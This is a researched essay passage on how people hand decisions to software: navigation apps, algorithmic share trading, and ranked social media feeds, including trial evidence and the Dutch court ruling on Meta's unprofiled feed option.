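Several technical improvements made this possible. *Automobile Traffic Guidance and Navigation Systems* lists comprehensive digital maps, faster computers and cheap storage. It also lists the end of Selective Availability in 2000, when the United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. Live traffic data also improved once ordinary phones supplied it. TravTek had 100 cars reporting travel times and too few sources of information about accidents. Waze, which also collects drivers' reports of jams and closures, had more than 65 million monthly users by 2016, according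 to a company figure that Samson and Sumi cite.

Phones also made it easier to ignore route instructions. About half of the Berlin drivers said it was essential for guidance to resume instantly after they failed to follow an instruction. Modern apps calculate a new route from wherever the driver has gone, so drivers can reject one turn and still get help for the rest of the trip. Easy rerouting may therefore lead more people to use guidance but follow a smaller share of its instructions.

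Feedback is quick but incomplete. A driver usually knows within the hour whether the predicted arrival time was right, but not how long the other route would have taken. Inman and colleagues noticed this problem in Orlando, where a driver sent along the fastest available road might still sit in traffic and blame the system, unaware that the alternatives were worse.

These changes came too close together to tell which contributed most to the growth in use. The Berlin survey suggests that better traffic data alone was not enough to increase use, which slipped after the live version arrived.

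### Sense of direction and bad directions

Drivers in Berlin reported that route guidance had strengthened their ability to find their own way, although long reliance on it might weaken that ability. In one survey, 55% said they had become more willing to experiment with routes when driving without the system, and 7% said they had become less willing. In the previous survey, about half said the system had taught them new routes that they would keep using without it. But most of these drivers already knew the city well, so the advice added to a mental map they had built unaided. People who rely on phone navigation from the time they move to a city may never build such a map.

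Memory tests are less reassuring than drivers' own impressions. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 regular drivers, those with more lifetime GPS experience were worse at finding their way unaided in virtual environments. They retested 13 people three years later, and those who had used GPS more in between had declined more steeply. The follow-up is suggestive, but the sample was very small and participants were not randomly assigned to use GPS or go without it. If GPS use does erode skill, delegation would reinforce itself, because drivers who know fewer routes are less able to challenge the advice.

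One driver in Samson and Sumi's study avoided following her navigation app when she could manage without it, because she felt "incapacitated" whenever it was unavailable.

Newspapers have long reported on drivers who followed directions into water or onto impassable tracks. Navigation apps spread anyway, though they might have spread faster without these stories. The field studies cannot show whether such accidents discourage use, because the Delft cameras recorded no crashes and the Federal Highway Administration found no evidence that TravTek caused any.

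They do show how people react to smaller failures. In Berlin, 44% of drivers said malfunctions in familiar areas had greatly reduced their confidence in the system, yet about nine in ten still normally asked it for advice there. In an experiment by Ma and Kaber, described by Lee and colleagues, drivers' trust fell more steeply than the accuracy of the directions. However, a driver with several free apps on a phone can lose trust in one and still get guidance from another. When an in-car system sent a driver in Samson and Sumi's study away from her destination, a passenger opened Waze and they followed that.

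### Many users, fewer decisions

The figures for navigation look inconsistent until one checks what each of them counts.

| Drivers | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TravTek visitors | Trips with a route planned on the system | 55% |
| TravTek residents | The same | 42% |
| Delft drivers | Trips with the device on | 23% |
| Seoul drivers | Compliance after requesting a route | 68–73% |
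| Samson and Sumi's drivers | Trips begun on a recommended route | 57% |
| The same | Trips with no deviation from the recommendation | 18% |

A rough calculation shows how far adoption can differ from the share of decisions. The Delft study cites surveys in which about a quarter of European drivers used a navigation system regularly. If those drivers had it on for 23% of trips and followed the route on 70% of those, software would have chosen the route for

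0.25 × 0.23 × 0.70 ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of all trips. The inputs come from different countries and mostly from before smartphones took over, and regular users drive more than other people, which would push the figure up. Even if it were three times too low, drivers would still have chosen most routes themselves.

An app's count of active users can include people who don't follow its route advice. One of Samson and Sumi's participants, a doctor in Manila, ran Waze on her way to work for the traffic updates but drove her usual route regardless.

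## Algorithmic trading

Competition pushes share traders towards automation, whereas it gives commuters less reason to follow route guidance. When good news arrives, a dealer who changes her prices by hand will sell at the old price to rivals whose computers react in thousandths of a second. Each firm that automates makes it more expensive for the others to keep trading by hand. Most of the people who handed these decisions to software worked for banks, brokers, exchanges and investment funds, and much of the money belonged to other people.

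### What the software decides

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares in one company. The simplest job it can give an algorithm is routing, which means choosing where to send an order when dozens of exchanges and private venues trade the same share. An execution algorithm also splits the large "parent" order into small "child" orders and spreads them over time. A common type aims to match the day's volume-weighted average price:

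VWAP = sum of (price × shares in each trade) ÷ total shares traded

If a tenth of the day's trading usually takes place in the first half hour, the algorithm buys about a tenth of the fund's order, or 5,000 shares, in that time. The fund still chooses the company and the quantity, and its standing permission lets the algorithm decide only timing, venue and price within limits.

Market-making firms leave more of the decisions to software. Their programs continuously offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, or spread. These firms may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

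Other programs choose what to buy. In index arbitrage, the software compares the price of a futures contract on a share index with the prices of the shares themselves, then buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other.

### How speed came to pay

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated the delivery of orders long before it automated decisions. In 1976 it began routing small orders to the trading floor electronically, and a successor system introduced in 1984 was carrying 90% of its volume 15 years later. In the early 1990s, the specialist, the floor dealer responsible for a given share, still had to press a button to complete each trade. The exchange belonged to its floor members, who welcomed technology that left their own position unchanged, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. In 1980 the exchange's chairman said the systems respected "the crucial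 importance of human judgment in making execution decisions".

Rival electronic networks had no trading floor to protect. By 1999 they handled about a third of the volume on NASDAQ, the dealer market, and one of them, Island, reached a tenth with 19 employees, according to the SEC Historical Society. Traflet and Gruver argue in *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* (2015) that these networks and the high-speed firms that followed owed their growth to decades of rule changes at least as much as to better computers.

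| Change | What it did | Effect on the payoff to speed |
|---|---|---|
| End of fixed commissions, 1975 | Brokers began to compete on price | Trading often became cheaper, and brokers that lost commission income traded more with their own money |
| Order Handling Rules, 1996 | Dealers had to display customers' orders that beat their own prices | More venues competed, so the first to spot a price gap between them could profit |
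| One-cent price steps, 2001 | The minimum step fell from 6.25 cents to one | Jumping ahead of a large order became much less risky |
| Regulation NMS, adopted 2005 | Venues could ignore better prices elsewhere if computers could not reach them at once | Slow exchanges lost orders |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained the effect of the one-cent step with an example in GAO's *Securities Markets* (2005). An investor bids $10.00 for 15,000 shares. Another trader sees the bid and offers $10.01 for 100. If the price rises she profits, and if it looks likely to fall she sells to the large investor at $10.00 and loses a cent a share. With the old step of a sixteenth of a dollar, she would have had to bid $10.0625 and risk over six cents. If the share will either climb to $10.25 or fall back, and fees are ignored, she breaks even when

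probability of a rise = price step ÷ $0.25

which is 25% with the old step and 4% with the new one. Her escape route lasts only until the large investor cancels the order or someone else fills it, so the tactic suits fast traders.

Large investors responded by hiding their orders, splitting them into smaller trades. The average NYSE trade shrank from 1,205 shares in 1999 to 393 in 2004, and a mutual fund company told GAO that an order that once took ten trades might now take 200. In a 2004 survey of more than 50 institutions by the Tabb Group, a consultancy, over 60% already used algorithms. They wanted anonymity and lower costs, and regulators were pressing them to show that they had got clients a good price. They probably also wanted to avoid placing hundreds of trades by hand.

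Regulation NMS then forced the NYSE to change. Under the earlier rule, brokers generally had to send an order to the venue with the best price, even if that meant waiting up to 30 seconds for a specialist to respond. The new rule protected only quotes that a computer could reach immediately. The NYSE opened its quotes to fully automated trading in October 2006. The SEC reported that between January 2005 and October 2009, the exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, and its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1% to 25.1%.

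The regulation also gave firms a new reason to compete on speed. Because orders had to go wherever the best price appeared, a firm that worked out that price before the official data feed did could guess where other people's orders would go next. Traflet and Gruver take this argument from Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys*. The official feed took only about five milliseconds to combine the exchanges' quotes, but that was long enough to make beating it worthwhile.

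### Why the estimates conflict

Published figures for the algorithmic share of US trading range from about a third to almost three quarters. In the table below, the first and third figures come from *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011), a newsletter from the consultancy The Brattle Group, and the second comes from the SEC's review. Cocksedge (2026) quotes the fourth in *Beyond the Data*, but it originated with JP Morgan and Bloomberg. The last two come from Coalition Greenwich (2024), a research firm that surveys institutional investors.

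| Date | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Under 10% | High-frequency trading, as a share of US equity trades |
| 2010 | 50% or more | High-frequency trading, as a share of total US volume |
| 2011 | Over 70% | High-frequency firms, as a share of volume on US exchanges |
| 2022 | 60–73% | Algorithmic trading, as a share of US equity volume |
| 2023 | 37% | Institutions' US volume that went through algorithms or smart routers |
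| 2023 | 59% | Value that the highest-paying institutions sent through algorithms |

Part of the conflict is over definitions. Traflet and Gruver distinguish electronic trading, which only needs a computer network, from algorithmic trading, in which a program decides details such as timing and price. High-frequency trading is a subset of algorithmic trading in which firms quickly enter and exit positions, often within milliseconds. It has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) points out, so researchers can define it differently.

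Estimates also depend on how trades are counted, because every trade has two sides. If high-frequency firms are on one side of 50 out of 100 equal-sized trades and on both sides of another 10, they take part in 60% of the trades but do only 35% of the buying and selling (70 of 200 sides). Middlemen also add volume. If a pension fund sells 1,000 shares to a market-making program, which sells them to an insurer a second later, the market records 2,000 shares traded, although only 1,000 passed from the fund to the insurer. Estimates for the whole market therefore exaggerate how much investors have handed over to software.

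Coalition Greenwich's figures come closer to measuring that. Its 59% covers the institutions that pay the most in commissions, which are roughly the busiest. Algorithms, routers and electronic crossing networks together handled 44% of volume across all institutions, and human sales traders still had the larger role. The algorithmic share had grown slowly, from 35% to 37% in a year, and managers expected it to reach 40% within three more years.

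Busy institutions have more tedious work to hand over, and they can also learn faster whether the software does it well. A currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, quoted by Cocksedge, said that a handful of algorithmic trades a week was too small a sample for significant conclusions. Institutions may also prefer a human for reasons that have little to do with execution. They used 55% of their US equity commissions to pay for research and advice, so some may give an order to a broker's sales desk partly to pay for the broker's analysts.

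### What followed the failures

Portfolio insurance, an early strategy, used a program to sell index futures as share prices fell, to keep a pension fund's losses within a set limit. The assets it covered had grown from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years, according to Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987). On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. The SEC's chairman testified that portfolio insurance, index arbitrage and other program selling made up 14.7% of NYSE volume that day (Ruder, 1988). He called such institutional selling a significant factor in the decline, but not its only cause.

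Accounts differ on how badly the strategy failed its users. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, found that most programs met their minimum returns but many did worse than expected, because the crash had removed the cheap trading and continuous prices they relied on. Rubinstein was a founder of the firm that invented the technique. Jacobs (1997), a rival money manager critical of the strategy, describes in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* how many investors fell substantially below their minimum returns. Investors still wanted protection after the crash and moved towards options, which they buy in advance and which do not require selling into a falling market. The inventors' replacement product raised half the $2 billion they had planned and closed after three years.

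Other program trading continued. It made up 12.6% of average daily NYSE volume in December 1988 and 7.6% in April 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). By September it had reached a record 13.8%. Prices fell sharply again the next month, and Kemper, a large money manager, stopped using four brokerages that program-traded with their own money. Three firms then suspended the practice for their own accounts but kept offering it to clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity*.

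In 1990 the NYSE introduced a rule that partly overrode index arbitrage programs. Once the Dow Jones index had fallen 50 points from the previous day's close, the programs could sell a share only if its latest price movement had been upward. After a 50-point rise, they could buy only if the latest movement had been downward. Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, compared 39 midday occasions when the rule took effect with 27 similar days before it existed. Within an afternoon, index arbitrage fell to less than a third of the expected volume, and arbitrage for clients to less than 7%. The rule could reduce the use of software this much without traders thinking worse of it. Stock and futures prices stayed linked, though gaps between them took longer to close.

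On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. For 20 minutes, in the SEC's words, markets "failed to execute their essential price discovery function". Exchanges responded by automatically pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast, and later by limiting how far prices could move. The SEC also required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reached an exchange, a rule it had proposed in January, before the crash. Angel, Harris and Spatt supported the rule in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, because they worried about brokers that let electronic traders into the market without adequate real-time controls.

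The rule had been in force for a year when Knight's controls failed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight needed emergency investment to survive, and the SEC later fined it for inadequate safeguards. The SEC's chair then asked staff for another rule on how firms manage the risks of their algorithms, as she explained in *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*.

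Neither failure seems to have reduced use for long. ITG's *Algorithmic Trading Usage* (2016) cites a Greenwich survey showing that the largest institutions increased their use of algorithms and smart routers by 10% between 2015 and 2016, though ITG was a broker with its own algorithms to sell. No single measure covers the months just before and after each event, so a brief dip may have gone unrecorded. Traders do seem to want human help in a crisis. Coalition Greenwich (2021) found that institutions relied heavily on their brokers during the market turmoil of 2020, although they kept using established algorithms. That caution has some basis, since the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

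### Competition and rules against trust

The best test of what drove the shift is to compare NASDAQ and NYSE shares before Regulation NMS. Electronic networks handled about 40% of trading in NASDAQ shares in 2003 but much less in NYSE shares. Some traders told GAO this was because the best-price rule sent most orders for NYSE shares to the NYSE. Many of the same institutions traded both kinds of share and could use the same technology for both, so general distrust of computers would have held them back in both markets. After the rule changed, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell sharply. The comparison is imperfect because NASDAQ had no trading floor and its dealers had less power to resist the shift.

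Technology was still necessary, and the SEC's 2010 review called it "a primary driver and enabler" of the change. But technology does not easily explain why trading in two groups of shares became automated years apart. The rules were not entirely independent of the software either. Program traders had lobbied since the 1980s against a restriction on short selling (selling borrowed shares), and the SEC repealed it in 2007.

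Trust played a part, but it mostly depended on how software compared with the people it replaced. In 1994 two economists showed that NASDAQ dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept spreads wide, and the SEC later investigated NYSE specialists for trading ahead of customers. According to the SEC Historical Society, electronic trading caught on early partly because its speed removed a long-standing suspicion of manual markets. Institutions also protected themselves from other traders by using algorithms to hide their orders.

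Institutions also had evidence that algorithms performed well. Data from firms that analyse trades showed institutions' trading costs falling by 30–53% after the move to one-cent price steps, although calmer markets probably helped. Institutions could therefore have come to trust their algorithms because they saved money, which makes it hard to rule out trust as a cause of adoption. But the pressure to adopt would have existed without trust, because even a fund that disliked algorithms had to trade in a market where others could step ahead of its orders by bettering its price by a cent.

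### The savers behind the orders

Low public confidence did little to slow algorithmic trading. Traflet and Gruver describe popular trust in US securities markets as low in the years when high-frequency trading was spreading. But the public had few chances to refuse, because brokers chose whose software would fill their customers' orders. When the SEC examined eight brokers with many small customers, it found that they sent nearly 100% of those customers' ordinary buy and sell orders to outside dealers. Most of the brokers either were paid for the orders or had a corporate link to the dealer. The payment was generally a tenth of a cent per share or less, which is up to 50 cents for an order of 500 shares.

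Members of a pension fund are further removed from the decision to use trading algorithms, because the fund also chooses the shares. Someone who opens an account with a robo-adviser or stays in a target-date fund can at least accept or leave the product. High algorithmic trading volume is therefore poor evidence of what individuals would choose for themselves.

Savers had some influence over program trading in 1989, when they could leave the market or complain. Stockbrokers protested that the price swings were driving customers away. Kemper's chief investment officer believed that these protests and Kemper's boycott had persuaded three brokerages to suspend program trading for their own accounts. Dean Witter Reynolds, which had already given up the practice, sent a letter criticising it to more than two million clients.

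## Ranked feeds and recommendations

Social network users let software choose much of what they read and watch. Unlike savers in a pension fund, they deal with the software themselves, often many times a day. But the company decides how the software works and usually makes the ranked feed the default, so new users delegate without asking to. They can still skip or hide posts and stop following accounts, but they seldom find out which posts the software left out. They therefore have less to judge it by than drivers, who know when they arrived.

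### How a feed chooses

A time-ordered feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A ranked feed starts by collecting candidate posts, often including some from accounts she doesn't follow. The software predicts how likely she is to react to each post in various ways, based largely on past behaviour. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score:

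score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all the reactions

In April 2023, Twitter's software was predicting ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

In an example with invented numbers, the software has three candidate items for one user. It weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a two-minute stay at 4.

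| Post | Posted | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's report on a local vote | 10 minutes ago | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.55 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 3 hours ago | 30% | 2% | 5% | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| A stranger's angry post about the vote | 9 hours ago | 6% | 8% | 5% | 0.06 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.06 |

A time-ordered feed would show the newspaper's report, then the photo, and would leave out the stranger's angry post. The ranked feed puts the angry post first and the newspaper's report last. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the scores would be 0.46, 0.52 and 0.34, and the angry post would fall to the bottom, even though the predictions about the user would stay the same.

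Companies choose these weights to suit their business. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits among the outcomes they optimize for, and the way a company sells advertising affects which of these matters most. Users influence the probabilities, mostly without meaning to, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a happy one.

### From newest first to ranked

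Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 and made a version sorted by popularity the default in 2009. Twitter kept its timeline chronological until 2016. When plans for a ranked timeline surfaced that February, committed users predicted the end of the service under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Twitter made ranking the default in March. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the opt-out rate during the rollout was in the "low single digits" (Morris, 2016, *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live*). Twitter also claimed broad increases in likes, retweets and replies.

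The protest and the opt-out rate probably reflected different groups of users. People who tweet about a change to Twitter are likely to be its keenest users, while the company's figure also included people who rarely looked at Twitter. Some of them may not have noticed the new order or known that they could restore the old one in the settings. The figure also covered only the first weeks after the change.

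Instagram began testing a ranked feed at about the same time and, after adopting it, gave users no way to switch back for years. In 2022 it brought back a time-ordered feed as an option called Following, alongside another for favourite accounts. Until then, no one could tell from Instagram's usage figures whether people liked the ranking or put up with it to see their friends' photos.

X, formerly Twitter, offers better evidence because by 2023 it had put the ranked and time-ordered feeds in separate tabs, "For you" and "Following". That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked active American users which one they had been using. 76% said the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% said the time-ordered one.

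The rise from a few per cent to 24% may be partly because switching became easier. A few extra screens made a large difference to autopay enrolment, and a tab takes less effort to find than a setting. But the later sample included only people who used X at least several times a month, and it relied on self-reports. Those on the time-ordered feed used X slightly more often than the rest and were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%). Twitter's opt-out rate in 2016 may therefore have been much higher among people like them than it was overall.

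### When researchers take the ranking away

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, run in cooperation with their owner, Meta. The researchers moved some consenting users to time-ordered feeds and left others on the default ranked feeds. Over three months, users with time-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active.

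Those users spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, according to Fortune (2023). TikTok and YouTube also rank their recommendations, so some people who lost one company's ranking replaced it with another's.

The time-ordered feed had mixed effects on what people saw. On both platforms it showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook it also showed less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These changes did not significantly affect users' political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes during the study.

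The drop in time spent is strong evidence that ranking holds people's attention, but weaker evidence that they prefer it. People with a time-ordered feed might leave sooner because it has become dull, or because they have reached posts they saw yesterday and are happy with a shorter visit.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the ranking instead of removing it. The study randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts among the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served. One alternative moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another inserted news from 95 credible sources.

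Averaged across the five alternatives, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The time people spend therefore seems to depend much less on the exact ranking than on having one at all, though the platforms' own software had already picked most of the posts that the extension rearranged. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and the sample left out people who removed it within a week. Some of them may have disliked what they saw, although the researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups.

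### Posts that people read but do not want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' opinions of individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

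Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the time-ordered ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the time-ordered political tweets. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37.

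Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service. At least on politics, however, ranking lowered people's approval of what they saw.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem has a cause beyond companies' incentives. Platforms infer what users want from what they do, which works poorly when a person's preferences are inconsistent. Someone who reads a hostile argument to the end at midnight, then wishes she had gone to sleep, has given the software evidence that she wants more hostile arguments. A company that wanted to make her happy could misread this as easily as one that wanted to sell her attention.

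Asking users what they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets she said she most wanted. It was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from her political opponents. It showed less hostility towards her own side but about as much towards the other.

These results come from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They may have given answers they would like to be true of themselves, though that would not easily explain why they rated ranked tweets higher overall but ranked political tweets lower.

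### Why switching off may not undo the effects

Gauthier and colleagues tested what happens when people on X switch between the ranked and time-ordered feeds, in either direction. They randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Nearly 5,000 people finished. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time, and the rate was 89% among those whose setting the researchers could observe.

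Because some participants had started on each feed, the study could measure the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations | Fell by 0.06, which could be chance |
| Views on policy and current news | Moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction | No significant change |
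| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
| Kinds of accounts followed | More conservative accounts, especially activists | No significant change |

The last row helps explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed showed people posts from political activists more often than the time-ordered feed did, and posts from news organisations less than half as often. Some participants who switched to the ranked feed began following the activists they saw there. At the end of the study, 11.7% of those who had switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the time-ordered feed.

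A time-ordered feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. If the ranking leads her to follow an activist, that activist's posts will still appear after she turns the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that being assigned to the ranked feed for seven weeks raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' time-ordered feeds by nine percentage points. People who turned the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

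This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes among Facebook and Instagram users, who had had ranked feeds for years before the experiment. However, the people who had chosen X's time-ordered feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control, and might have reacted more to any change. The political direction of the effect is also specific to X in the summer of 2023, and another platform's ranking could shift people's views in a different direction or not at all.

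Turning off a ranked feed only partly overrides the software. It stops the software from making new choices, but the user keeps the results of many old ones, which now look like her own choices. By contrast, a traveller who stops letting software buy her flights does not usually find that it has changed where she wants to go.

### Acceptance, habit or lack of choice

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says people are better off with ranking. Social Media Today quotes him on the company's tests of a feed containing only accounts that users follow. Some people were happy and some forgot they were in the test, but on average people used Instagram less over time and reported being less satisfied with it. Their friends then received fewer likes and messages and used it less too. In September 2026 he said engagement falls by half without the algorithm, according to The Next Web's *Instagram's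 head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*.

The drop in satisfaction is the more useful part of this account because it doesn't treat time spent as a measure of happiness. But Mosseri gave no figure for the drop there, and Instagram sells advertising around the engagement that ranking produces. The people who forgot they were on a time-ordered feed complicate both sides of the argument, because someone who can forget that can also stay on a ranked feed for years without having any opinion of it.

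Regulators have put more weight on habit. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations put users' brains into "autopilot mode" (Tamsut, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*, 2026). TikTok strongly rejected this. The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. A month later Meta agreed to change both apps to settle a case in which US states accused it of designing addictive products for children (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The preliminary findings and the settlement cannot establish how much adult use is habit.

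Surveys can suggest how many people would opt out of personalised recommendations if asked. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States and found that about 20% would opt out, with Germans especially inclined to. The campaign group People v. Big Tech reported a much higher figure in *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens*, published before the 2024 European elections.

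| People counted | Response to ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users in 2016 | Switched it off during the rollout | Low single digits |
| Active US users of X in 2023 | Were using the time-ordered feed | 24% |
| Survey respondents in six countries | Would opt out of personalised recommendations | About 20% |
| EU citizens in the campaign group's poll | Wanted recommendations based on profiling turned off | 61% |

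The 61% and the 20% can be consistent, since a person can want companies to turn profiling off for everyone without intending to look for the setting herself. The similarity between the 20% and the 24% is more interesting because the first measures stated willingness and the second measures reported behaviour, though they come from different populations.

Most users probably accept ranking mildly, while perhaps a fifth or a quarter would choose something else if it were easy to do so. Heavy use can't show how large that minority is, because the usage figures include them too.

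Some users may want a different ranking rather than no ranking. Instagram lets users edit a list of topics to tell the software what they like. It introduced the list for short videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the main feed. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* describes the feature and predicts that people won't use it. Editing the list lets users delegate slightly less, but the software still creates the initial list and chooses the posts.

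### The right to an unprofiled feed

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed is one way to comply. The law doesn't require platforms to make the unprofiled version the default.

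No public figure seems to exist for the share of Europeans who have chosen it. The Next Web calls adoption "modest" without giving a number, and says the industry has taken this as proof that people don't want the option. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still inviting bids for research into how often users switch.

Low adoption would be hard to interpret because companies have made the option awkward to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Instagram hid its unprofiled feed behind a logo and removed direct access to messages for anyone who chose it. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* confirms that mobile users reach the feed by tapping the Instagram logo and then "Following". Facebook and Instagram also returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between its sections.

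Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the act by failing to preserve users' choice, as Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains. The court reasoned that someone who moves to another part of an app has not thereby chosen to be profiled again. Making her repeat the choice at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes her autonomy. It ordered Meta to

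- keep a Dutch user's choice when she changes section or closes and reopens the app or website
- make the unprofiled option directly and easily accessible on the home pages and short-video sections where it had fallen short

As a model, the court pointed to Meta's own comment sections, where users can change the sorting with a direct click.

Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. This was too late for the October election, which had made the case urgent. About 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March. Meta appealed, but just before the hearing it dropped its substantive objections and mainly contested whether the case was urgent and whether the deadline was fair. The appeals court upheld the order on 10 March (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological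 feeds*, 2026). According to Bits of Freedom (2026), the court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because it considered the earlier limit "an insufficient incentive for compliance".

By August, Bits of Freedom had spent months testing the apps. It concluded in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now appeared to be following all the court's orders, though it still questioned whether Meta had done so on time. Since Bits of Freedom brought the case and had good reason to look for faults, this is fairly good evidence that the switch works.

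The ruling applies only in the Netherlands. Elsewhere, the campaign network EDRi (2026) has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its option to turn off profiling-based recommendations counterintuitive and hard to reach.

The Dutch changes allow a useful comparison. Since January, most Dutch users have had a feed choice that lasts, while Belgians and Germans have had the older design. If many more Dutch users now choose the unprofiled feed, the awkward design was holding people back. If few do, most were probably content with the ranked feed or indifferent to it. Meta could check this in its own records, but the opportunity may not last, because it has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and Fabbri notes that a win could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU.

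## Personal disclosure on social media

A company can rank posts for a user only because it has a record of what she has read, liked and followed. Similarly, an AI agent can't choose a suitable flight without knowing when the traveller is free and what she can afford. Delegation therefore depends on disclosing personal information, though disclosure is not itself delegation. Disclosure is also a well-documented case of people giving up control that they had said they valued.

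### The News Feed protest and Beacon

Before September 2006, Facebook users had to check each friend's profile for changes. News Feed, launched on 5 September, gathered those changes on each user's home page. A student at Northwestern University started a protest group, and Time reported that more than 745,000 people joined within 72 hours. That was roughly 7% of Facebook's approximately 10 million users. *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Ruchi Sanghvi, one of News Feed's creators, later said about 10% of users had threatened to boycott Facebook or delete their accounts.

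Hoadley, Xu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Privacy as information access and illusory control* that News Feed revealed no more information than was already available. But it made that information much easier to see. Before News Feed, someone who removed her relationship status could hope that few people would notice, but now her friends might read about it on their home pages.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised within days. Facebook kept the feed but added settings that let users exclude particular events from it, such as leaving a group or removing a relationship status (Facebook, 2006). Time found no significant boycott and noted that joining the protest had taken less than a minute. Silicon Republic reported that Facebook's data showed people using the site more.

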